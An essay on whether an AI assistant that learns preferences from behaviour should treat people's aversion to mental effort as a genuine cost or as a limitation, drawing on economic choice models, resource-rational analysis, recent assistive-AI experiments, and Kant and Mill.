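# Whether Aversion to Mental Effort Is a Value to Respect or a Limitation to Correct

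## What mental effort is, and how an assistant learns from people who avoid it

People often settle for a worse option because finding the better one would take hard thought. An AI assistant that learns what people want from what they do can count this dislike of thinking among the things a person cares about, or treat it as an obstacle to getting them. Suppose a woman keeps her old insurance plan although another plan is worth $300 a year more to her, and her other choices show that she switches only when the gain exceeds $400. Whether the assistant would serve her better by pressing her to compare the plans or by leaving her alone depends on whether the $400 threshold reflects something she cares about or an obstacle to it.

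Her behaviour is common. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) discusses research in which consumers keep their health insurance plan even after it has become worse than an alternative in every respect. The plan they first chose works like a default in later years. Economists can reproduce this inertia by adding a switching cost to their models, but a good fit doesn't show that people who switch actually incur that cost.

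### Effort and the avoidance of it

Mental effort is the exertion felt in demanding thought, such as comparing options, holding items in memory or planning ahead. Effort aversion is the tendency to avoid it, even when this makes the choice somewhat worse. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, a review by Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), distinguishes how much a person puts into a task from its cognitive cost to her and from how it feels. These usually rise together, but not always. Vision takes a great deal of neural computation, yet people don't find it effortful, and many people do crosswords for fun even though they are demanding.

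One account explains the unpleasantness of mental effort by opportunity cost. A mind can do few demanding things at once, so a person who spends an evening on insurance tables can't give that attention to anything else, and the unpleasant feeling reflects what she is giving up. Boredom fits the same account, since someone whose mind is idle is also giving up something better. If this is right, effort aversion carries some information about real losses.

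Researchers measure how much people dislike mental effort by raising the reward for good decisions and watching whether people try harder, or by asking how much people would pay to get out of a laborious mental task. The woman's $400 resembles the second kind of measure and has the same weakness. Schulze and colleagues point out that people avoid difficult tasks partly because they hate making mistakes, which looks the same from outside as avoiding effort. Some of the $400 may therefore reflect her dread of picking the wrong plan.

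### Working back from choices to wants

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices or other behaviour. Many preference learners rely on inverse planning, which means assuming a model of how people plan and reasoning back from someone's actions to the goals or rewards behind them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a forward model as one that predicts action from beliefs and desires. For example, it predicts that a person who wants a burger, and believes there is a burger place down the street, will walk down the street. An inverse model starts from the walk and infers that the person wants a burger. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces inverse planning to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009 on how people understand one another's actions,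 and connects it to inverse reinforcement learning, the engineering method of recovering a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour.

The inference is only as good as the forward model inside it. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. The probability that a person picks option c is

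P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option, the sum runs over all the options she could have picked, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. To run the model backwards, the learner begins with some prior probability for each possible reward function, multiplies it by the probability which that reward function gives to the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

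This is still the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of AI outputs and the system learns a reward from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches treat β as a fixed parameter for how noisy the feedback is overall.

The formula does not include the cost of choosing. It includes only the options' rewards and β, and for any β above zero, the option with the higher reward is more probable. If β is 0.01 per dollar, a woman who would gain $300 by switching plans would keep her old one about 5 per cent of the time. Lowering β raises that figure, but never above one half. The model can therefore explain an occasional lapse as noise, but it cannot produce a steady habit of keeping the worse plan at any setting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,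 2024) makes the general criticism that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, which random noise around the optimum does not capture.

One derivation of the Boltzmann model does involve thinking. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a result by Ortega and Braun that the Boltzmann rule is the best policy for an agent who starts out indifferent between her options and can use a limited amount of energy, set by β, to find out which is good. On this reading, β limits how much the agent can think. But the woman already has a plan, so she does not start out indifferent, and the formula does not favour an option because it needs no thought.

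### Paying for thought

Resource rationality supplies the missing term. It is the theory that people make the best use of limited mental resources, weighing the benefit of more thought against its cost. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, state the objective for a single decision. Of all the procedures h that a person's brain can carry out, the best is the one that maximises

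E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

that is, the expected value of the choice minus the expected cost of the thought behind it. The cost depends on how long the procedure runs, how much mental capacity it ties up, and what that capacity would have been worth elsewhere. A rule of thumb can come out ahead of careful comparison on this measure even though it picks worse options. Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, is the classic example. Lieder and Griffiths do not imagine that anyone solves this problem in her head, which would take a good deal of thought in itself. They suppose that evolution and learning have already found serviceable rules for most of the decisions people face.

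In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) study a small case, deciding when to stop deliberating. A person must predict whether a stock will rise or fall. She wins one point if right and loses one if wrong. Before answering, she can deliberate. Each step takes λ points off her score and gives her one piece of evidence, which is as likely to point upwards as the stock is to rise.

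Suppose she begins with no idea what that probability is. A guess then scores zero on average. One step of thought raises her chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes her prediction worth a third of a point, so the step is worthwhile if λ is below 1/3. A second step alone cannot improve her prediction, because she keeps her answer if the new evidence agrees with the old, and has no reason to prefer either answer if it disagrees. It helps only by allowing a third step to break the tie, so going past the first step is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/20. A person with λ at 0.5 should therefore guess, one with λ at 0.1 should think once and stop, and one with λ at 0.01 should continue for longer while the evidence is close. Each does as well as she can after subtracting λ for each step, although the guesser will be wrong most often.

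People sometimes think too much rather than too little. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, people gather more information than is optimal.

### What she acts as if it costs

In the stock problem the experimenter sets λ. Nobody has set it for the woman with the insurance plan, and an observer has only the $400 to go on. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, provide notation for this situation. Let u(x) be how good option x is for her, leaving aside the trouble of choosing it. Let γ be her as-if cost: the cost of choosing actively that would explain her behaviour, whether or not she would really bear it. Her behaviour maximises

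u(x) − γ · [x is not the default]

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. She leaves the default when the gain in u is larger than γ, and for her γ is $400. One might ask how she could know that the gain falls short of $400 without having compared the plans. She need not know it. The definition requires only that her choices follow the pattern, whatever goes on in her head.

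Her welfare is

u(x) − π · γ · [x is not the default]

and the one new symbol, π, is the normative share: the fraction of the as-if cost, from 0 to 1, that really lowers her welfare. The gross value of an option is u(x), how good it is for her before subtracting any cost of thinking. Its net value is what remains after subtracting πγ, the part of the cost that she really bears. If she compares the plans and switches, she gains $300 in gross value and $300 − $400π in net value.

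On the value reading, effort aversion is part of what the person values, so the effort of thinking counts in full and π = 1. Switching would leave the woman $100 worse off, so she is right not to switch. On the limitation reading, effort aversion only limits how well people pursue what they value, so π = 0 and she forgoes $300 every year with no benefit in return. At π = 0.75, switching and staying are equally good for her.

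Several familiar explanations of behaviour put π between 0 and 1. She may dislike the effort of comparing plans but overestimate how much the job will take. Or she may be present-biased, giving future benefits too little weight against a cost she must bear today. If the comparison really costs her $200 and she counts future gains at half their worth, she will act as if it cost $400, and π is one half. If she simply forgot that she could switch, Goldin and Reck would set π at 0, however large γ appears to be.

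The difficulty arises because these stories can all fit the same record of choices. Goldin and Reck hold that standard methods can recover u and γ from what people choose, but not π, and they find it hard to imagine a convincing empirical test for π. A woman who would suffer from an evening of comparing plans and another who would barely notice it can both stay put at $300 and switch at $500.

### Predicting her and acting for her

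Both sides agree that a preference learner should model the cost of thinking in order to predict what people do. The as-if cost appears in the equation for behaviour whatever π may be, and a learner that leaves it out will misjudge either when the woman switches or what she thinks of the plans. Methods exist for estimating such costs and limits from behaviour. For instance, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases of a decision-maker whose attention is limited.

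The dispute is over whether an assistant should count the cost when it acts on the person's behalf. That depends on the equation for welfare, where γ is multiplied by π. The vocabulary of resource rationality makes it easy to miss the difference between a cost that predicts behaviour and one that counts towards welfare. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as representing the cost of cognitive resources explicitly in the agent's utility function, and notes that recent proposals in AI safety have adopted it. Predicting behaviour well does not justify giving an assistant the whole function as a statement of what the person wants, though the name "utility function" makes that easy to do. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and say they did not design it as a new standard for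 assessing human judgments. According to Goldin and Reck, whether the as-if cost is normative seldom matters for predicting behaviour, but it can reverse the best policy on defaults.

How much π matters also depends on the kind of help. If an assistant could find the better plan and move the woman to it without her having to think, she would gain the full $300 on either reading. With most help, she has to say which doctors she wants to keep, read a recommendation, and decide whether to believe it. The more thinking the assistant requires of her, the more its advice depends on π, which her choices do not reveal.

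## The case that dislike of thinking is part of what a person values

Holders of the value reading set π at 1 because a person experiences an hour of hard thinking much as she experiences an hour in a queue. If she pays $10 more at a nearer shop to save half an hour's walk, nobody thinks she has failed to pursue her interests, since she has an interest in the half hour as well as in cheap groceries. On this view, the same is true of an evening spent comparing insurance plans. She bears the strain, so a choice that spares her from it can be the best one all things considered. An adviser who tells the woman with the $400 threshold that she is simply losing $300 therefore misstates her interests.

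### Thinking as an ordinary cost

Kool and Botvinick (2014) draw on the economic theory of labour supply, which explains how workers divide their time between work and leisure. It assumes that workers prefer a fairly even balance of the two to an extreme of either. If mental work follows the same pattern, rest from thinking is a good that people accept worse choices to get, and they will give up more for it when they have had little of it. The woman would then find the insurance tables a greater burden after a day of exams than after a day at the beach.

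People also accept ordinary costs when the gain is large enough. Someone who won't walk half an hour to save $10 may do it to save $50. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) bases his theory of thinking aversion on such a person, a standard economic agent with an unusual cost. She will think very hard if the stakes justify it and hardly at all otherwise. He contrasts her with a boundedly rational agent, whose behaviour, he says, does not respond to incentives. The woman with the insurance plan is closer to Ortoleva's agent, since a large enough gain would make her switch.

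How much thought is worthwhile also depends on what the person cares about. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who values the advance of human knowledge above everything else. She can rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics, while a person who cares nothing for such knowledge may rationally end up with serious misconceptions about the universe. They propose always judging a person's rationality relative to her own goals, preferences and cognitive constraints.

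### When a shorter list is worth more

In standard choice theory, extra options can't make a person worse off, because she can always ignore them. Ortoleva begins with a case that seems to break this rule. Three phone companies differ only in their calling plans. Company A has three plans, company B has those three and three more, and company C has all six and 34 others. A customer may prefer B to A because B is more likely to have a plan that suits her, and also prefer B to C because she dreads choosing among forty.

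He studies such a person through her choices among menus, where a menu is a set of options from which she will choose later. She first ranks the menus, then thinks and picks an option from the one she has. Her ranking depends on both how good the options in each menu are and how much trouble it will be to choose among them, and the theory has to separate the two.

To do so, Ortoleva uses lotteries over menus. Suppose a coin will decide whether the customer chooses from a short list or a long one, and she must say in advance what she would take from each. She has to think about both lists whatever the odds. If she would like the odds to shift a little towards the long list, the reason can't be that it saves her thought, because the amount of thinking is about the same. She must expect to get something better from the long list. These small shifts reveal how she ranks menus by their contents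 alone, which Ortoleva calls her genuine preference.

The axioms then say how the two rankings must behave:

- Between single options, or lotteries over single options, she follows the ordinary independence rule of expected utility theory, since there is nothing to think about. If she prefers one to another, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.
- Her genuine preference is transitive. If the contents of A beat those of B, and those of B beat those of C, then those of A beat those of C.
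- If a single option beats a menu on contents, she prefers it to the menu outright. This is thinking aversion itself, and Ortoleva models it on the definition of risk aversion, with a single option in the place of a sure payment.
- Suppose she is indifferent between menu A and a single option p, and between menu B and a single option q. Then she likes a lottery over p and q at least as much as the same lottery over A and B, which would make her think about both menus.

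He adds technical conditions on continuity and on the existence of best and worst options. For the phone case he also assumes that a larger menu is never worse on contents, and that if a group of options adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing to a larger menu that includes the first. A person who satisfies all this ranks menus as if the worth of a menu A were

W(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u(y, s) − C(A)

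where s stands for each way her tastes or needs might turn out, μ(s) is its probability, and u(y, s) is how good option y would be in that case. The maximum runs over the options in A. The sum is therefore the average value of the best option on the menu, and C(A) is the cost of thinking that she expects. C is zero for a single option and never negative.

Suppose the woman is choosing insurance from scratch. Plan A is worth $600 to her if she will need a specialist next year and $200 if she won't, and plan B is the other way round. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, and will work out which one applies before she chooses. A broker offers her plan A on its own, a short list with both plans, or a long list with both plans and ten others. The long list has slightly better contents, but she expects choosing from it to take far more thought.

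| Offer | Value of contents | Expected cost of thinking | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a alone | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| Short list (2 plans) | $600 | $50 | $550 |
| Long list (12 plans) | $640 | $150 | $490 |

She takes the short list, although the long list includes everything on it. If a coin decided which list she got, and she had to plan her choice from both in advance, the thinking would cost her $200 in total. Raising the chance of the long list from 50 to 60 per cent would then add $4 to the value of what she gets and leave the $200 unchanged. She would welcome that change, which would show that she turns down the long list when the broker offers it outright because of the thinking it requires.

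We can also calculate the cost of thinking from her choices. She would trade the long list for a single plan worth $490, but on contents alone she values the list as much as a single plan worth $640. The $150 difference is what she expects the thinking to cost. Ortoleva proves that once the scale for the contents is fixed, the cost function is fixed too.

He cites an experiment by Salgado (2006) in which people had to choose from 50 lotteries, but could first have a computer replace the set with five drawn from it at random. They could not see the five before deciding. Forty-eight per cent took the offer, compared with 32 per cent when the original set held 25 lotteries. Because the computer drew at random, the smaller set could not reflect an expert's judgement the way a short wine list might. People behaved much the same whether or not they knew they would later learn which lottery had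 been best, which is evidence against fear of regret as an explanation.

### Deciding how much to think

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, also start from choices among menus, but their agent decides how much to think. In their example, a coin toss will send someone either to a seafood restaurant, for tuna or salmon, or to a steak restaurant, for filet mignon or ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait and choose afterward. If working out what she would like at one restaurant costs her $3 of effort, waiting costs her $3, while planning ahead costs $6, half of it for a meal she will never eat.

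Ergin and Sarver's key axiom is her preference for waiting, which they call aversion to contingent planning. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then choosing from A is at least as good as making a plan that covers both, with chance deciding which part of the plan takes effect. Another axiom covers cases where her choice from a menu takes effect only with some probability, and otherwise she gets a fixed dish. Changing the fixed dish must not change which menu she prefers, because her thinking is as likely to matter as before. They also assume that her ranking is complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and that adding options to a menu never makes it worse.

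Under these axioms the worth of a menu is

V(A) = max over G of ( E[value of the best option given what G reveals] − c(G) )

where G is a way of contemplating her tastes and c(G) is its cost. She picks the G that gives the best result after the cost. Ortoleva's formula has no such choice in it. The menu comes with a cost, and she pays it.

In the insurance example, Ergin and Sarver's agent can ignore ten of the plans on the long list and think about the other two just as she would with the short list. The long list is therefore worth at least $550 to her, and she never prefers the short one. Now suppose that comparing even two plans would cost $250. Ergin and Sarver's agent would pick one without thinking and get $400 on average. Ortoleva's agent may expect to compare them anyway, which makes the short list worth only $350 to her, so she would rather have the broker hand her plan a.

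In Ortoleva's model, someone might pay $250 for an improvement of $200 because agents can expect to think more than they would now consider optimal, as if they were "tempted" into it. They choose the smaller menu to protect themselves. Ergin and Sarver leave overanalysis out of their model and suggest that regret might produce it. They also assume that reading a menu takes no effort, but finding out what one likes does. Salgado's experiment gives some support to Ortoleva's model but isn't conclusive. Someone who could ignore options without effort might have picked five lotteries at random herself, so she had nothing to gain from the computer's offer. However, she could still have accepted it out of indifference.

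### What an assistant should do if the cost counts

An assistant that accepts the value reading should try to maximise net value, subtracting the person's effort in full. In the example, cutting the long list to two plans makes its contents worth $40 less but saves her $100 worth of thinking, so the assistant should cut it, even though one of the missing plans might have suited her slightly better. Putting the two plans first and leaving the others a click away would work equally well if Ergin and Sarver are right about her, but if she is closer to Ortoleva's agent, she may click and regret spending the evening comparing plans.

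The length of a menu is only a rough guide to how hard it is to choose from. Ortoleva points out that adding ten million dollars as an option on a wine list makes the choice easier, because nobody needs to look at the wines. He also imagines a diner who likes lobster above everything else and faces a menu with two lobster dishes. If the restaurant replaces one of them with a different dish, the menu is as long as before, but she knows at once what to order. An assistant can therefore save a person a good deal of thought by removing closely matched options at the top of a list, and the person loses little because those options are nearly as good as each other.

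The purpose of the thinking also matters. Ortoleva distinguishes the effort of searching a menu for an option a person already knows they want from the effort of finding out what they want, which he calls the introspection cost. An assistant can take over most of the search. It can read forty plans in seconds, but it can't tell from the plans how much the woman would mind changing doctors. It has to ask her, and she has to think to answer. In Ortoleva's model, she needs to resolve her uncertainty only as far as the choice requires. If the same plan is best whether she expects two visits to the doctor or six, the assistant doesn't need to ask which she expects.

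The dinner example suggests that the assistant should also delay some of its questions. A thorough system might ask her at the start what she would want if her doctor left the network, if she moved to another state or if she had a child. Most of these things won't happen, and she can think about the rest when they do.

The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Without any thought, the woman gets $400 on average from the short list. Knowing whether she will need a specialist raises this to $600, so the assistant should ask her about it unless she would pay more than $200 to avoid the question. The ten remaining plans can add only $40, so if she would pay $100 to avoid considering them, the assistant should leave them out. Some people would prefer to hand over the whole decision, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended as choosing not to choose.

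Researchers have begun to automate this kind of help. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, treat a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented, as a change in how burdensome particular mental operations are. They assume a decision-maker who is close to resource-rational, and derive the nudges that would help her most. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes a later test, from 2023, in a game with five baskets and five prizes. Players lost 2 points for each cell of the table they uncovered, but six cells were open from the start. In one condition, the researchers chose three of the six at random and the other three to maximise the player's expected reward under their model. An assistant could do something similar by deciding which facts about a plan to show first. But the game's rules deducted points for uncovering a cell, so finding out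 more certainly had a downside for the player, whereas outside the laboratory an assistant has to assume that it does.

### Whether a cost of thinking can excuse anything

A theorist who is free to decide how heavily to count the effort of thinking can make any behaviour look sensible. If a man drives home drunk, the theorist can always say that working out the risk would have taken more thought than it was worth to him. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in a commentary published with the article by Lieder and Griffiths, call this way of explaining bad decisions the laziness doctrine, and they mention drunk driving and the hundreds of people who have died while taking selfies. Taken to its extreme, they argue, the claim that people do as well as their mental limits allow is empty, because the way a brain is built constrains everything it does.

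Lieder and Griffiths accept that their approach gives a modeller two more things to adjust, the mental resources a person has and the penalty the model assigns to using them. They reply that modellers must either base their assumed constraints on evidence or test them. This is good practice, but it restrains the modeller without making the theory less flexible.

The axioms do better, because they rule out particular patterns of choice. Suppose the woman would rather have a list whose contents she values at $380 than a single plan worth $400. No cost of thinking can explain that, since the single plan is better and needs no thought. She may enjoy choosing. Or suppose she prefers the short list, and also wants better odds of getting it when she has to think about both lists anyway. Then something other than effort puts her off the long list, perhaps a plan on it that she is afraid of being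 talked into. Ergin and Sarver's axioms rule out any preference for the shorter of two lists when one contains the other. They also rule out a preference for planning for both restaurants over just choosing at the one she likes better.

How well this reply works depends on which choices the observer can see. Ergin and Sarver report Ergin's earlier result that, for menus without lotteries, a costly contemplation model fits a person's ranking if and only if adding options never makes a menu worse. No other feature of her choices can count against the model. The sharper restrictions come from choices that involve lotteries, which rarely occur in daily life. A preference learner that has only a woman's insurance records can't check for aversion to contingent planning, because nobody has asked her to make plans that depend on a coin toss, so the objection still has most of its force in that case.

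Other work on when people stop thinking can be read either way. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) identify the properties that a person's reasoning must have before her decision to stop can be represented as weighing costs against benefits. In a working-paper version, they call these properties "weak and intuitive" and conclude that the approach is justified for a large class of problems. A defender of the value reading can welcome that conclusion, but a critic will point out that weak conditions exclude little, so meeting them is only slight evidence that a person is weighing anything.

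As for the drunk driver, Lieder and Griffiths answer that resource rationality concerns how well a person's ways of thinking do on average, across all the situations she is likely to meet. Even an ideal thinker of this kind will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. This protects the theory from counterexamples but somewhat weakens the value reading, because an assistant helps with one decision at a time. Even if the woman's habit of leaving her insurance alone serves her well in most years, it may serve her badly this year, and the assistant can't rule that out just by knowing that the habit is generally good.

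### Whether she bears the cost that fits her choices

A person could satisfy all the axioms without disliking thinking. Ergin and Sarver describe a variant of their model in which contemplation doesn't reduce her utility, but she can't do more than a fixed amount of it. This variant is a special case of the general model, so her choices still satisfy every axiom. The $50 or $150 that fits those choices would then not measure anything she feels.

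A defender of the value reading can try to rule out this case by varying the stakes. Someone held back only by a fixed limit has no reason to think less when $30 is at stake than when $3,000 is. If she does think less for $30, she is saving something, which may be discomfort or may be attention she wants for other things. Giving up that attention would also be a real loss, provided that she does put it to some use.

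Responding to stakes is not enough, however, because a person can weigh the stakes against a mistaken valuation of the effort. If she is present-biased, for instance, she may act as if avoiding a comparison of plans were worth $400 to her when it is really worth $200. Asking her in March whether she wants a short or a long list of plans in November would help. The work of choosing and the benefit of the plan are both still in the future, so she discounts them alike, and her answer should reflect the true $200. Asking also rules out forgetting, since it presents her with the decision. Ortoleva's menus suit this purpose, as long as enough time passes between choosing a menu and choosing from it.

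A choice made in advance can't show whether the woman has overestimated the work. The C in Ortoleva's formula is the cost she expects, and he notes that his theory does not predict what she will do once she has the menu. The defender therefore needs evidence from people who have done the thinking. One could have her choose from long lists several times and then ask whether she would still give up $60 to avoid another. One could also compare her forecasts with measurements of felt effort taken during the task in experiments.

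Even if the forecasts are accurate, it is unclear why Ortoleva's agent would spend $250 worth of effort on a $200 improvement. If she can't stop herself, she still bears the effort, and an assistant that cares about her should keep the long list away from her. The defender can accept this and still count all of that effort. But then the person who most clearly shows a dislike of thinking, by paying to have fewer options, is someone who expects to decide badly how much to think, which is a limitation.

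## The case that dislike of thinking is a limitation

People who consider dislike of thinking a limitation compare the woman who never reviews her insurance to a chess player who loses her queen to a trap five moves deep. The player didn't want to lose her queen. She didn't look far enough ahead, and she would have made another move if a friend had pointed out the trap in time. It makes little difference whether she couldn't look further or just disliked the work. On this view, an assistant that counts the woman's dislike of thinking among her aims will help her keep getting results she doesn't want.

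### What a shortcut is evidence of

People choosing an insurance plan say they care about the price, the cover and whether they can keep their doctor. They rarely mention wanting the choice to be easy. If someone compared the plans for the woman and offered her the better one, she would presumably take it, provided she trusted the offer. Keeping her old plan is therefore poor evidence that she likes it. A learner inferring her preferences should look for choices she made under better conditions.

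Limits can even make people look as if they don't care about the result. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated users who must look at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, remember it, and then turn into the arm that holds a matching object. All the users seek the same reward and differ only in how quickly they forget. A user with a perfect memory looks once and walks to the right arm. A user with a 70 per cent chance of forgetting the object at each step goes back to look again. A user who forgets immediately never visits the room, because looking wouldn't help, and picks an arm at random. An observer who assumed that this last user had a normal memory would probably conclude that she didn't care which arm she reached.

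To allow for such limits, a learner needs some account of what they are. It could use a list of known biases, but psychologists may not have found them all. It could infer the biases from behaviour along with the preferences, but then too many explanations fit, including that a person reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. This assumption gives grounds for expecting some errors and not others. It can explain a habit, for instance, as a way of avoiding effortful planning, and it gives no support to the idea that people do the opposite of what they want.

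Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find the theory attractive as a way of judging people. It treats them as rational by a forgiving standard, so a learner can allow for mistakes when it infers their preferences from their decisions. It also gives more weight to decisions that people deliberated over for longer. Such a learner associates the woman's preferences with how she would act if she were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed", rather than equating them with her behaviour.

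One careful choice can outweigh several hurried ones. Suppose the woman's snap choices between a cheap plan and a broad plan match her considered preference 60 per cent of the time, and her choices after an hour's thought match it 90 per cent of the time. She has picked the cheap plan twice in a hurry and the broad plan once after an hour's thought. The probability of this record is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if she prefers the cheap plan, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if she prefers the broad one. A learner that started with even odds should now be 80 per cent confident that she prefers the broad plan, although she chose the cheap one more often. It would take six hurried choices of the cheap plan to outweigh the careful choice, and six would be enough only if she decided afresh each time instead of repeating an earlier choice.

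How long someone deliberates is an imperfect guide to how much to trust their choice. People tend to think longest when the options are close, so a slow choice may only reflect a hard case. A learner should compare it with choices of similar difficulty before trusting it more.

A deeper problem is that the same theory also counts the effort of thinking against its benefits, as the value reading does. If that effort counts in full, the woman who keeps her old plan has made no mistake. Calling her choice a mistake assumes that it should be judged by the plan alone. Defenders of both readings can agree that an hour's thought would give better evidence about which plan suits her. They disagree about whether the hour is worth spending when she would rather not, and the choice she would make after thinking doesn't settle that.

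### Working around the limitation

If effort aversion is a limitation, an assistant can work around it by thinking for the person, as a calculator does arithmetic for someone who is bad at it, or correct it by getting the person to think more, as a tutor would. Two recent designs for assisting people with limited reasoning take the first approach.

The assistant that Zhu and colleagues built for the maze watches a user's moves and infers how fast she forgets and what she currently remembers. It keeps several guesses about her rate of forgetting and, for each one, a set of guesses about what is in her memory. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. Across simulated users with eleven different rates, the average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 moves and by 95 per cent within 78. Different rates can lead to similar moves, and in one run with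 a true rate of 0.4, the assistant took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6. Related methods estimate a latent inference budget, which is how much computation a person can do before acting.

The assistant can stay silent, remind the user of something she saw, or tell her which way to go. It receives no penalty for silence, a small one for a reminder, and a larger one for an instruction. After training, it mostly stayed silent with users who had good memories. It gave many more hints to moderately forgetful users, and its reminders came near the end of an attempt, just before they had to turn. With the most forgetful users, it relied more on direct instructions, since they would probably forget a reminder at once.

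This assistant's objective includes the user's mental effort only through the penalties for hints. The objective is the reward from the maze minus a fixed penalty for each hint, which Zhu and colleagues say accounts for both the user's cognitive load and the computation behind the hint. The penalty is the same whether a user finds hints tiring or welcomes them. It is also smaller for reminders than for instructions, although the user has to work out for herself what a reminder implies. An assistant designed to spare her effort might well penalize reminders more than instructions. The strain of trying to remember doesn't reduce the reward, though walking back for another look does, because it takes time.

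The designers also told the assistant what every user wants, so it never has to determine whether someone who skips the room is forgetful or would rather not bother, which is the question in the insurance example.

A later design infers wants and limits together. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program or a text, which the user accepts or rejects. A sweeping rewrite may be better than a small patch and still be too much for her to check. The probability that she accepts is

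P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]))

where ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has, d is how far it departs from what she has, and g turns that distance into a burden of evaluation. ρ is how heavily the burden weighs with her, and κ is how sharply she responds to the balance between gain and burden. Unlike the plain Boltzmann model, this formula can produce a steady habit of turning down improvements. With a gain of $300, a burden of $400 and κ at 0.01 per dollar, the woman with the insurance plan would accept the better one only 27 per cent of the time.

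The assistant infers the user's preferences and the values of ρ and κ from her answers. It must make a proposal at every step, but it can choose how ambitious to be. In one set of simulations, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, six steps from the start, and the burden of a proposal grows with the square of the distance it covers. When ρ is 0.3, the end she wants is worth 9.5 to her, but proposing it straight away imposes a burden of 10.8, so she will probably reject it. If the assistant instead makes two proposals of three steps each, the burden is only 2.7 each time, and she will probably accept both.

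The assistant isn't told which branch she wants, and it has five proposals to identify it and get her there. It succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs, against 21.5 per cent for a planner that also learned about the user but planned only one proposal ahead. A planner that was given her preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99 per cent. When evaluation was easier, with ρ at 0.18, planning further ahead did not help.

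The assistant makes some proposals mainly to learn about the user. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, her answer reveals most about ρ when she is more likely to reject the proposal than to accept it. With their example values, she would accept the most informative proposal less than one time in five. In a separate test that allowed only two proposals, the assistant always began with a modest suggestion, which helped it learn which of two goals she preferred. It succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs, compared with about 55 per cent for planners that went straight for a goal.

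In this model, the user spends effort evaluating proposals, but the assistant's objective leaves that effort out. The effort helps predict whether she will accept a proposal, but the assistant's score depends only on how good the final state is for her. The assistant therefore spares her effort only when it would lead her to reject the proposal. In Goldin and Reck's notation, it maximises gross value and sets π at 0. This may do little harm if she can reject a proposal at a glance. But if she reads each one carefully, nothing in the objective discourages the assistant from sending her five long documents in pursuit of a $1 improvement.

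In both papers, the simulated users behave as the assistant's model assumes. The experiments therefore show that the methods can work if the model of the person is right, but not how people would feel about the help or whether they would find the proposals a strain to read.

### Getting the person to think

Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) is a classic attack on letting others think for us. Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He holds people responsible for it when they lack resolve and courage rather than understanding, and he blames most of it on laziness and cowardice. A man who has a book to understand things for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet need not trouble himself, as long as he can pay. The people who take over this work, whom Kant calls guardians, warn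 him that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thinks they exaggerate the danger, since people would learn to walk after a few falls.

Kant's distinction between lacking understanding and lacking resolve matters for an assistant. The user who immediately forgets the object can't help it, and nothing in his argument counts against telling her which way to turn. The woman with the insurance plan could read the tables if she made herself. Kant would see her reluctance as a failing that an assistant makes easier to live with when it reads the tables for her.

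John Stuart Mill argues in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise their perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. These abilities, like muscles, grow only with use. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Part of Mill's argument is about results. A person who never compares anything may lose the ability to do so, which is also a common worry about using AI.

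But Mill then sets results aside. He grants that such a person might find a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and even say prayers. Exchanging the men and women of his own day for these machines would be a considerable loss, he says, even though he thought those men and women were starved specimens of what human beings could become. Kant's argument doesn't depend on better outcomes either. He accepts that people who begin to think for themselves will make mistakes at first, and he regards thinking for oneself as every person's calling.

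Suppose an assistant can find exactly the plan that the woman would choose after an evening with the tables. If the only complaint about her shortcuts is that they lead to worse choices, the assistant solves the problem completely. With π at 0, her welfare is the same whoever does the thinking. Kant and Mill would still see a reason for her to do it herself, because they think the effort can be good for her even if she hates it and it doesn't change the choice. The normative share can't represent this benefit, because π would have to be negative.

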